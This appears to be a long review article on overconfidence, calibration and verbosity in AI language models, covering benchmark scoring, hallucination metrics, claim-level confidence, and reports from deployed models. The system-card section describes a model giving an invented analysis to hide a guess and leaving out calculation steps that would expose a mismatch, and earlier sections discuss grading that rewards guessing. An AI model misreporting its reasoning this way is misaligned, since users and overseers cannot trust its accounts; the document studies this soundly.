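The paper compares the trained model with a score that is based on ten sampled answers and had an AUROC of 0.999. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the score counts how many of the ten answers are right, which requires an answer key that a deployed model would not have.

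### How grading can teach guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They argue that some errors like this are to be expected after the first stage of training, because nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

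Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead, but most tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but its grading instructions might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details.

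If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including abstaining, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors. The test sets a confidence threshold, t, and deducts t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns 0. The expected score for answering is then:

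> expected score = p × 1 − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is greater than 0:

> p > (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)
>
> p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t
>
> p − pt > t − pt
>
> p > t

So the model should answer only if its chance of being right is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, which doesn't match its formula.) With an 80 percent chance of being right, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. With a 70 percent chance, the score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. At exactly 75 percent, both choices have an expected score of 0.

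Some school and university entrance examinations have used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the usual benchmarks to adopt them and to state the threshold in each question's instructions. Without a stated threshold, cautious and bold models might each suit a different penalty. With a stated threshold, the same model could answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9, and researchers could check whether its behaviour changed appropriately. This would test whether the model acts on its uncertainty, without requiring it to state its confidence as a number.

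A model can still misjudge how likely it is to be right when wrong answers are penalized. If it acts as though its chance were 90 percent when it is 60 percent, it will answer at t = 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, and expect to gain. Its average score will instead be 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. That negative score would reveal the overconfidence, and training on it should discourage the guess. Ordinary accuracy scoring would reward the same guess with an average of 0.6.

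### What a hallucination rate measures

At least one prominent test, AA-Omniscience, already deducts points for wrong answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In the launch article, Artificial Analysis (2025) makes much the same argument about incentives as Kalai and colleagues.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, gives each model three results. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly. The net score runs from −100 to 100, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and treats abstentions as neutral. It is 0 when right and wrong answers are equally common, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, or t = 0.5. The third result is the hallucination rate:

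> hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the rate isn't the share of the model's answers that are wrong, although its name might suggest that. Three hypothetical models, each asked 100 questions and giving no partial answers, show the difference.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
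|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| B | 80 | 2 | 18 | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| C | 20 | 8 | 72 | 20% | 10% | 29% |

Models A and B have the same accuracy but very different hallucination rates, while B and C have the same hallucination rate but very different accuracy. An answer from C is more than twice as likely to mislead a user as an answer from A, although C has a much lower hallucination rate.

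Real models differ as widely. Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, both Google models, share the lowest rate on the current leaderboard, 4 percent.

Claude Fable 5.2 resembles model A. At maximum effort, it has the leaderboard's highest accuracy, 79 percent, and highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as Artificial Analysis' description implies, about 12 percent of its answers were wrong. Dividing that by the 21 percent of questions it did not answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57 percent, though about 87 percent of the answers it gave were right. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, has a hallucination rate of only 8 percent. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed on an earlier version of the leaderboard, 1 percent, also belonged to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

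A model with high accuracy can still guess often. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at its release, 57 percent, but a hallucination rate of 86 percent. This means it gave wrong answers to 86 percent of the questions it did not get right, or about 37 percent of all questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36 percent.

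Developers can reduce the rate without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and that accuracy did not fall. These figures can't be compared directly with those on the current leaderboard, because version 1.1 of the test, launched in October, removed questions that had become too easy.

The hallucination rate does not measure calibration either. Suppose a model is 90 percent confident in each of 100 answers and gets 90 right. It is perfectly calibrated, and answering every question was the correct choice at any confidence threshold below 90 percent. But its hallucination rate is 100 percent, because it answered all ten questions it got wrong instead of abstaining. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of 0. The formula also has no separate category for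 a wrong answer that begins with "I'm not sure, but", which would usually mislead a reader less than the same answer stated as fact.

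## Checking whether certainty in long texts is supported

A long answer usually mixes established facts, inferences and guesses, so a single confidence score can't show how reliable each claim is. If a model gives an answer with 20 claims a score of 80 percent, each claim could have an 80 percent chance of being true, or the model could be sure of 15 claims and have a 20 percent chance of being right about each of the other five. A reader who wants to know which claims to check needs a score for each one. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a biography in which the model can't verify a date and so assigns that claim a confidence of 0.3.

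### Comparing the wording with the evidence

The claim-by-claim method has four steps:

1. Split the text into separate claims, keeping their hedges and conditions.
2. Rate how certain the wording of each claim sounds.
3. Judge how strongly the evidence supports the claim.
4. Compare the two ratings.

For the second step, researchers often have a judge model rate assertiveness from 0 (not at all assertive) to 1 (extremely assertive). The instructions in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), for example, rank "almost certain" above "very good chance". *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses similar instructions and compares the judge's ratings with human ones. In both papers, the judge must give the top score to a reply that avoids the question, so a high average could partly reflect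 evasive replies.

For the third step, suppose a user gives a model a council's report on a new cycle lane. According to the report, the lane opened in May, and a counter recorded 40 percent more cyclists in June than in April. June was also much drier. One shopkeeper thought that trade had improved. The model writes:

> The lane opened in May. The counter seems to have recorded 40 percent more cyclists in June than in April. The lane caused the increase. It may also have helped local shops.

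Suppose later research shows that the lane did cause the increase but did nothing for the shops. The ratings might look like this:

| Claim | Certainty of wording | Support in the council's report | Difference | Later found to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lane opened in May | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | true |
| The counter recorded 40 percent more cyclists | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 | true |
| The lane caused the increase | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.4 | true |
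| The lane helped local shops | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | false |

A fact-checker who knew the outcome would object only to the claim about shops, although the model expressed the right amount of doubt about it. Comparing the wording with the evidence instead flags the claim about the cause and the needless doubt about the counter. The claim about the cause is true, but the dry weather could also have explained the increase, so the model had no good reason to be certain. The average difference is 0 because the overstatement and the understatement cancel out, so researchers should also average the absolute differences, which gives 0.2 here.

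### Research reports that overstate their sources

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, applied a version of this method to long reports with citations. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if the cited documents support part of it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. A program extracts each report's main conclusions. One agent then searches the cited documents for evidence that supports a conclusion, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The program groups the evidence by topic, and a judge model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

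In one example, a report concluded that generating images token by token "appears more promising" than building on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works differently. In one of the cited papers, people preferred images from the paper's own token-based model, Emu3, to those from a Stable Diffusion model. But Emu3 scored lower than the Stable Diffusion model on another test. The word "appears" expresses some doubt, but readers can't tell from it that the answer depends on the test.

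The table gives results for one of the four benchmarks, with 63 to 65 reports from each system. The researchers consider a score of 3 or higher materially misleading and a score of 4 or higher severe.

| System | Average score | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 1.93 | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 1.95 | 28.9% | 3.2% |
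| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 2.36 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 2.52 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Gemini also cited two to five times as many documents as the GPT models, which gave the sceptical agent more places to find objections. That probably doesn't explain Gemini's scores, though, because reports with more citations scored hardly any worse than others by the same system (the correlation was 0.03).

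The researchers think systems overstate more when they read less of what they cite. This can't be the main reason systems differ, since Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited and still had one of the lowest overstatement scores. The method measures only overstatement, so a system could probably score well by hedging every conclusion heavily.

Summaries of individual studies can overstate too. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee that compared models' summaries of scientific abstracts and articles with the original texts and with digests by experts. *Generics in science communication* (2026) cites the study as evidence that models overuse generics, which are statements about a whole category that don't specify how many cases they cover. For example, a summary might turn "The drug reduced pain in most of the 60 adults in the trial" into the generic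 "The drug reduces pain." A program that counts words like "certainly" would not flag the generic.

The 2026 paper on generics also suggests a possible cause. Models rated scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople and experts did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, while people clearly disliked them. If models overrate how credible generics are, they may write too many of them. But neither this survey nor the smoothing study is a replication of Peters and Chin-Yee's work, so it remains unclear whether newer models overgeneralise in the same way.

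### Definite accounts of vague remarks

People in meetings often say things like "this is too great" without explaining what "this" is. If an assistant reports the remark as an objection to the cost, it may have guessed right, but the transcript doesn't show that the speaker meant the cost. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, call this kind of error overconfident paraphrase. They tested three OpenAI models on 20 meeting transcripts and found 1,049 answers that were unfaithful to the transcript or incomplete. A language model sorted these failures into categories, and overconfident paraphrase was the most common, with 286 cases (27.3 percent).

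Other categories also involve unjustified certainty. In 16.9 percent of the failures, the assistant gave an exact number or a supposedly complete list that the transcript didn't support. In another 13.4 percent, it presented a tentative discussion as a final decision. Together with overconfident paraphrase, these two categories make up 57.6 percent of the failures.

The researchers deliberately searched for failures, so these rates don't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. A planner model tracked which kinds of question had caused problems and assigned more questions to those kinds. On five of the transcripts, 7.1 percent of the questions produced a failure with this method, compared with 2.9 percent when the program chose the kinds at random. If the planner happened to find one kind of failure early, that kind could end up with a larger share.

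A model can also produce fewer overconfident paraphrases even if they make up a similar share of its failures. They accounted for 29.4 percent of failures by GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest of the three models, and 28.3 percent of failures by GPT-4.1-mini. But GPT-5.2-chat had far fewer failures overall, so it produced about 52 overconfident paraphrases, compared with about 148 for GPT-4.1-mini.

The judge model that identified the failures was fairly reliable. It caught 91.6 percent of 239 errors the researchers had inserted into good answers, though only 78.6 percent of altered numbers. On a separate set of answers, about 85 percent of the failures it reported were real. That set included many answers the researchers had made worse on purpose, so false alarms could make up a larger share of the reported failures when real failures are rare.

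### Hesitancy that expresses no doubt

Bakhshi, who wrote the invented sentences about sleep deprivation, studied exaggeration and hesitancy in 225 argumentative texts, 75 each by human experts, human non-experts and language models. The human texts all date from before November 2022, to exclude any written with AI. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote essays of about 1,500 words on the experts' topics.

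A genuine marker of uncertainty, such as "probably" or "judging by the biopsy results", shows how sure the writer is or what the claim is based on. Performed hesitancy only sounds cautious, as when a writer calls a question "deeply nuanced" without identifying what is uncertain, or says the answer depends on a definition without giving one.

| Writers | Genuine markers per 100 sentences | Performed hesitancy per 100 sentences | Texts that end undecided |
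|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 28.3 | 5.7 | 2.7% |
| Non-experts | 18.2 | 5.8 | 8.0% |
| Models | 24.2 | 11.4 | 24.0% |

Performed hesitancy appeared in the models' essays at about twice the human rate. However, their prompt included an instruction to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks the instruction reduced performed hesitancy, but it could also have encouraged stock phrases about complexity. A comparison with essays written without it would help settle this. A language model labelled the markers, and Bakhshi did not formally check its labels against those of human coders.

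Bakhshi also concludes that the models' rhetoric was stronger than their evidence justified. This rests on a divergence score:

> divergence = (rhetorical devices per sentence × performed hesitancy per sentence) / (genuine markers per sentence + 1)

Rhetorical devices include lists of three and rhetorical questions. The models' average score was 0.017, compared with 0.009 for experts. But the formula multiplies by performed hesitancy, so doubling the hesitancy doubles the score even if the rhetoric stays the same. An exaggerated text with no performed hesitancy scores 0, and Bakhshi's own exaggerated sentence about sleep deprivation is one example.

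Bakhshi did not check whether the evidence supported any of the claims. Declaring a question settled too early is a more direct sign of overstatement, and the models did not differ significantly from people on this measure. The evidence that models overstate is therefore much weaker than the evidence for performed hesitancy.

Performed hesitancy makes a text longer without making it better calibrated. Here are two ways to qualify the claim about the cycle lane:

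> The effects of cycle lanes are complex, with no easy answers. The lane caused the increase.

> The lane probably caused the increase, though June was also drier.

The version about complexity is longer (16 words compared with 11) but still states the cause as a fact. Readers don't need its first sentence, so this version is verbose as well as overconfident.

Genuine hedges can also be unnecessary. "Seems to have" adds three words to the claim about the counter and makes a well-supported fact sound doubtful. If a model adds "probably" to every sentence, readers can't tell which claims to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a score for how well the wording of each claim matches the model's internal confidence. A perfect match scores 1, and wording unrelated to confidence scores 0.5. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so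 their hedges are a weak guide even to the models' own confidence.

### Calibration and humility

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that calibration is not the same as epistemic humility, which means claiming no more than the evidence justifies. The paper is a philosophical argument and reports no experiments. In its main example, a model has 70 percent confidence in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But it words every answer as "The answer is X", so users can't see that three in ten are wrong.

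The example shows that good internal calibration doesn't guarantee honest wording. Calibration can still be the right thing to measure, because researchers can test the calibration of the wording itself. If readers take "The answer is X" to mean 100 percent confidence, the wording in this example has a calibration error of 0.30.

DeVilling also compares two weather forecasters. One gives a 60 percent chance of rain, and it rains on about 60 percent of the days with that forecast. The other says "It might rain" when confidence is low. DeVilling considers only the second open about uncertainty, but the first tells people more by giving a number.

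The distinction is more convincing when a model is accurate but the evidence doesn't support its claim. If a model usually guesses causes correctly, its flat statements about causes could be well calibrated, but the council's report would still not justify saying that the lane caused the increase. A user who checked the answer against the report would find that the report didn't settle the question.

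Models can also be too cautious in accepting a claim. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 results from biology experiments and asked them for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. The models ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752. But their probabilities were generally too low, and their Brier scores were no better than if they had always answered 50 percent.

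The researchers call this underconfidence, but a model that gives a 20 percent chance to hypotheses that are true 40 percent of the time is also overconfident that they are false. The researchers measured stated probabilities, so the models might behave differently when writing a report.

DeVilling proposes dividing the certainty of the wording by the strength of the evidence, with 1 as the ideal. The claim that the lane caused the increase would score 1.0 / 0.6, or about 1.7. This ratio works badly when the evidence is very weak. A cautious guess with a certainty of 0.2 and support of 0.05 would score 4, while a flat assertion with support of 0.5 would score only 2, even though the assertion is more likely to mislead. Subtracting support from certainty seems more sensible, since it gives 0.15 for the guess and 0.5 for the assertion. DeVilling offers the ratio as a guiding principle and does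 not consider it ready for use.

### Expressing doubt about individual claims

Liu and Wang train a model to list its claims with a confidence score for each before it writes an answer. The final answer includes only claims that score above a chosen threshold and shows their scores. They found that rewarding accuracy and calibration together led the model to give every claim high confidence, so they trained the two separately.

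To teach calibration, they showed the model pairs of responses with the same claims but different confidence scores, and trained it to prefer the version with corrected scores. They then rewarded accurate claims without changing how the model assigned confidence:

> reward = sum over all claims of (1 if the claim is true, 0 if not) − 0.6 for each claim

A true claim therefore earns 0.4 points and a false one loses 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected score only if it has more than a 60 percent chance of being true. Kalai and colleagues' proposal for penalising wrong answers also sets a threshold of this kind.

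The table compares the original model with the fully trained one on two sets of requests.

| Measure | LongFact, before | LongFact, after | Biographies, before | Biographies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 74.5% | 90.2% | 45.7% | 65.9% |
| AUROC | 0.591 | 0.669 | 0.691 | 0.676 |

The answers became much more accurate, and on a separate test the model did not lose much coverage. The 39.9 percent improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to another trained model, which scored 47.1 percent on biographies. Calibration did not improve everywhere, and on biographies the expected calibration error rose from 0.124 to 0.189. With an AUROC below 0.7, a confidence threshold will also remove some true claims and keep some false ones.

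Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, put the confidence into words instead. Their program works as follows:

1. Sample 20 answers to a question and measure how often they agree.
2. Adjust this agreement rate using the model's accuracy on earlier questions.
3. Look up hedges that convey roughly that level of confidence.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with one or more of these hedges.

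The calibration error of the wording fell by 45 to 59 percent on three sets of questions. Simply prompting the models to hedge gave worse results. But the researchers used three small language models instead of human readers, both to build the list of hedges and to score the rewritten answers. They checked these models against human ratings, but the benefit for human readers could still be smaller. They tested only short answers. In a long answer, the program would have to estimate confidence and choose a hedge for each claim.

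*It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained to mark claims in their reasoning traces as certain or uncertain. Wikipedia supported an average of 50 percent of the facts in the largest model's answers when its trace contained mostly confident markers, compared with 41 percent when most markers were uncertain. For the smallest model, the figure was 17 percent in both cases. In the other models, answers that followed mostly uncertain traces also contained 15 to 20 percent fewer facts. A gap of nine percentage points is a fairly weak warning, and a user who sees only the final answer would miss the markers.

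*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) proposes making unsupported claims less specific, and cites research in which this worked better than deleting them from long answers. For example, the model could replace "The lane caused the increase" with "Cycling increased after the lane opened". The council's report fully supports the second sentence, so the model can state it without a hedge.

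## Reports from deployed models

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic tried to make its programming assistant, Claude Code, less wordy by adding a line to the assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Claude Code alternates between writing text and making tool calls, which are requests to run something, such as a file search or a test. The new line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Anthropic withdrew the change after four days.

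According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company spent several weeks testing a line in Claude Code's prompt that set length limits, and found no drop on the evaluations it ran. After users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic investigated by removing individual lines from the prompt to see what each one did (ablation) and by running a broader set of evaluations. On one of these, the length limits lowered the results of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3 percent, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

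### What the failed length limit shows

The drop is small, and Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give a margin of error. With many evaluations, one score could fall by chance, although that is less likely when two models do worse on the same evaluation. Anthropic also attributes the harm to the line in combination with other prompt changes.

If the drop was real, the limit on text between tool calls is the more likely cause. That text can affect the code written after it, because a model chooses each token based on what came before, while the final response comes after the code is finished. The limit on text between tool calls also had no exception for difficult tasks. This explanation is a guess, since Anthropic reports only the effect of the whole line.

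Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems. Some text may therefore help the model work through a problem even if it is useless to the reader. Such text is verbosity in the finished response, but stopping the model from writing it could make the result worse. A product can avoid this problem by hiding the working text instead of forbidding it.

The result is weak evidence about chat answers, because a chatbot doesn't usually need tool calls to explain a word or name an author. Coding evaluations mostly check whether a program works, so they can detect harm from a length limit but not the benefit of an explanation that is quicker to read. Cutting length did little apparent harm to the MDIA medical system's answers, but it led most models in the Phare tests to spread more misinformation.

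The length limit was also only one of three changes that affected Claude Code that spring:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Length limits | April 16 | April 20 | 3 percent drop on one evaluation |

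Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, so the length limits can't explain the earlier ones. The bug also shows that repetition can come from the product around a model, though someone reading only the responses could easily blame the model. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for more than an hour, but it did so at every later turn. The model then repeated itself because it no longer had a record of why it had done things.

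### Models that write less by default

A developer can also train a model to write less, which reduces the need for length limits in prompts. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that OpenAI's November guide describes the model as more concise by default and suggests revisiting prompts that ask for concision. An instruction written for a wordier model might now make answers too short.

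"More concise" is a comparison with earlier models. OpenAI made a similar comparison before in its *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, which described that model as having "generally lower verbosity" than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Even a series of such improvements doesn't show how much unnecessary text remains. Measuring that requires a fixed baseline, such as YapBench's minimal answers.

Some outside evidence suggests that the GPT-6.2 models write less. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. In *OpenAI may be in cost control mode*, micjm (2026) compared models with opponents given the same work. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used fairly typical amounts of reasoning, but the GPT-6.2 versions used unusually little and also produced unusually short output. The blogger suspects that OpenAI tuned them to save money. These counts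 don't show whether the models cut padding, since a model can also use fewer tokens by checking its work less or writing shorter code.

The best default also depends on the product. OpenAI warned in its guidance for the earlier GPT-5.5 that conversational products might need explicit instructions about warmth and giving reasons. It also offered a verbosity setting, which defaulted to medium, and suggested starting with low for concise responses.

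### Shorter text can be harder to read

Text can also become shorter by leaving out words that help the reader. Here are two ways to express a doubt about the cycle lane from the earlier example:

> The June counter uplift is weather-confounded.

> The counter recorded more cyclists in June, but June was also dry, so the lane may not be the cause.

The first version has 6 words and the second has 20. The first would score better on length, but many readers would have to work out what it means, and someone who hadn't seen the council's report might not be able to.

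新浪科技's *GPT-6.2 官方使用指南来了！8 段提示词，建议抄作业* (2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's guide, reports that after a long task, GPT-6.2 Astra's final answer may use abbreviations from its own reasoning or from other AI agents. The guide suggests telling the model to write for someone who hasn't seen the earlier work and to include the necessary background. It also warns against treating short variable names and dense one-line expressions as concise code. TechFeed reports that the guide for the earlier GPT-6 Astra recommended asking for plain words and no invented compound terms.

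*When Students Write with AI* (2026) examines papers by engineering students. One AI-assisted paper described part of a method as a "requirement-to-check-to-decision loop". The phrase means an ordinary design process, but readers have to work out how the three nouns are related.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, investigated how common such wording is. They counted features that earlier research had linked to slower or more difficult reading, including:

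- three or more nouns in a row, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator"
- nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it"
- things described as acting like living creatures, as in a conversation "eating its own tail"
- clauses that leave out an optional "that"
- pairs of words that rarely occur together
- long distances between words that belong together grammatically.

The researchers collected 120 chat conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from 14 models. Nine were recent large models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. All nine used more rare word pairs than comparable human texts, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs normally used for living things. Most also used longer grammatical connections and more stacked nouns in conversation. However, the chats were compared with film and television subtitles. Dialogue is probably simpler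 than most written explanations, so some of the difference may come from the kind of text.

Clark and colleagues made a second comparison that avoids this problem. They translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but tends to produce more common wording. If a feature became less frequent, the model had probably used it where a plainer alternative was available. Most of the difficult features became less frequent, especially in chat and coding.

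Translation could have this effect on almost any text, including text by people. However, it hardly changed the number of rare word pairs in text from the older Llama models or the basic version of Olmo, an open model. The change was larger for the Olmo version trained to follow instructions and larger still for the reasoning version, which suggests that later training makes the wording less ordinary.

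The study counted difficult features but did not test readers, so it doesn't show how much longer people take to understand these answers. A strong model doesn't have to write difficult prose. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and the difference was clear in eight of them. The study predates GPT-6.2, so it doesn't show whether that model's shorter answers are harder to read.

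### How a length penalty changes wording

Clark and colleagues also tested whether pressure to be brief could cause this kind of wording. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. The training rewarded correct sentences and, in some runs, deducted points for length. The model could express each event in a longer or shorter way, for example by including or omitting an optional "that".

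Without a length penalty, the model chose the shorter form anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the run. With any length penalty, it almost always chose the shorter form, and for the two constructions with "that" it did so more than 98 percent of the time. People vary their choice with the context and are more likely to include "that" when the next words are hard to predict.

The preference spread to uses of "that" outside the training, but only to one of four unrelated constructions. It also developed more gradually when the researchers penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The experiment shows that a length penalty can remove small words that help readers, but not that such penalties caused the dense wording of the large models, whose training the researchers couldn't observe.

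There is evidence that preference training makes answers longer. Clark and colleagues suggest that the pressure towards dense wording comes from a different stage of training, in which a program checks answers to mathematics and coding problems and rewards correct solutions whether or not a person can follow them. A model might therefore write too much because of preference training and too densely because of this other stage. Removing whole paragraphs would help with the excess length, but removing words within sentences could make the wording even denser.

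### Confident answers from an unsure model

Developers can look for overconfidence by comparing a model's answers with its private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't do. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 describes such a review. A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes when releasing it.

The review covered about 1.5 million attempts at tasks from the last phase of Opus 5's training. Opus 4.8 summarised them and looked for patterns in the summaries. Claude models also read about 400 attempts in full, and a person checked the notable findings. The clearest concerning pattern was that Opus 5 gave confident final answers that its reasoning didn't support.

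In one example, a model had to identify which cube could be folded from a flat pattern. It wrote in its reasoning that the usual answer to such puzzles was B and that, without a clearer picture, it would choose B. But it told the user that the diagonal lines had to meet at the edges and that only one option achieved this, an analysis it had not done. The stated reason also explains almost nothing, since any correct answer would be the only option that fits.

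Guessing was reasonable if the task required one of the listed options, but the model was wrong to hide the guess and invent an analysis. If the training program checked only the answer letter, a false explanation would not have lowered the model's score.

Anthropic calls the number of such cases surprising but gives no rate. Most of the cases involved mathematics. Even several thousand cases would be less than 1 percent of the 1.5 million attempts. A rate would not have shown how often users receive such answers, because training tasks differ from ordinary requests.

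Evidence from other parts of the system card gives a mixed picture:

| Kind of evidence | Result for Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Comments from people who tried it before release | Overconfident and unsupported claims were a theme, often followed by dramatic retractions |
| Monitoring of use within Anthropic | Seriously misleading accounts of how the model got an answer were rare, at less than 0.01 percent of responses |
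| Simulated conversations scored by another model | Fewer mismatches between reasoning and behaviour than for Opus 4.8 |
| A test of unfamiliar software commands | Nearly perfect, and better than all earlier Claude models |
| Factual questions from AA-Omniscience | More right answers than Opus 4.8, but also slightly more wrong ones |

These results don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different behaviour. The 0.01 percent figure includes only cases at least as serious as an example in which the model calculated 3,300, found that this wasn't among the options, chose 3,600, and left out the part of the calculation that would have exposed the mismatch. A reply that merely sounded too sure would not have counted.

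In the software test, a simulated colleague gives the model a command that wouldn't work and asks for something similar. The model scores well if it reads the documentation before running anything. That is a good habit, but the test doesn't show whether the model expresses uncertainty when there is nothing to look up, as with the cube puzzle. Anthropic calls this an overconfidence test, so the nearly perfect score could mislead someone who saw only the name.

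Early users of Opus 5 also reported a fault resembling a reasoning loop. The model sometimes kept reconsidering its answer or rechecked answers it had already verified, especially at higher effort settings. Some outside users found that it did worse at those settings. Anthropic does not say how often this happened either.

OpenAI has published error rates based on real ChatGPT conversations, though for models that are now old. In a chart for GPT-5, OpenAI compared four models that could search the web:

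| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, an earlier reasoning model | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, main version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The reasoning version of GPT-5 made far fewer errors than o3 while giving nearly as many correct claims, so brevity can't explain most of the improvement. The main version made about 13 percent fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o, so some of its drop in responses with a major error may come from making fewer claims. Like AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, these figures don't separate hedged errors from confident ones.

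### The same questions every day

Outside testers can ask a model the same question repeatedly, even though they can't read its private reasoning. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff marked by hand the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

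Repeating a question can reveal overconfidence without asking the chatbot for a confidence score. If it gives a firm answer on Sunday and a conflicting one on Monday, though the facts haven't changed, at least one answer was too certain. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, but many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims surrounding the more sensitive questions.

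Some answers presented outdated information as current. This can be overconfident even if the information was once correct, since a model that can't determine whether a rule has changed should give the date of its information. Several chatbots also gave rules from one part of the UK as though they applied in all four nations. A very short answer may be overconfident because it leaves out a necessary condition, such as where a rule applies.

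Full Fact didn't score overconfidence separately. One of its five criteria, transparency, includes expressing uncertainty but also covers citing good sources and distinguishing facts from opinions, so a chatbot could improve its transparency score by adding links without expressing any more uncertainty. The test used only 22 questions, chosen partly for their importance in British public life, so the results can't provide a general error rate.

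### Which faults users report

Individual users can describe a model's faults in detail, but they can't tell how common those faults are. In *Using Opus 5 Without Going Insane* (September 2026), Svihla reported that the model often buried the answer to a simple question in several paragraphs. Svihla also found that it guessed how software worked instead of reading the documentation, then built confident explanations on the guess. When told to stop adding caveats at the end of its answers, the model kept adding them in different words.

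In one case, Svihla asked why some tests ran only on Unix, and the model replied in about 130 words. When told to simplify, it gave the main reason in 28 words. In another case, shortening the answer made it easier to understand and its error easier to see, but Svihla notes that it was "still wrong".

The shorter version of a reply can leave out information, although Svihla says that it almost always contains the same answer, so nothing is lost. In the second example, the long reply listed three places where a program could look for a user's login details, and the short one mentioned only two. Svihla may not have needed the third, but a developer who did would not have known it was missing.

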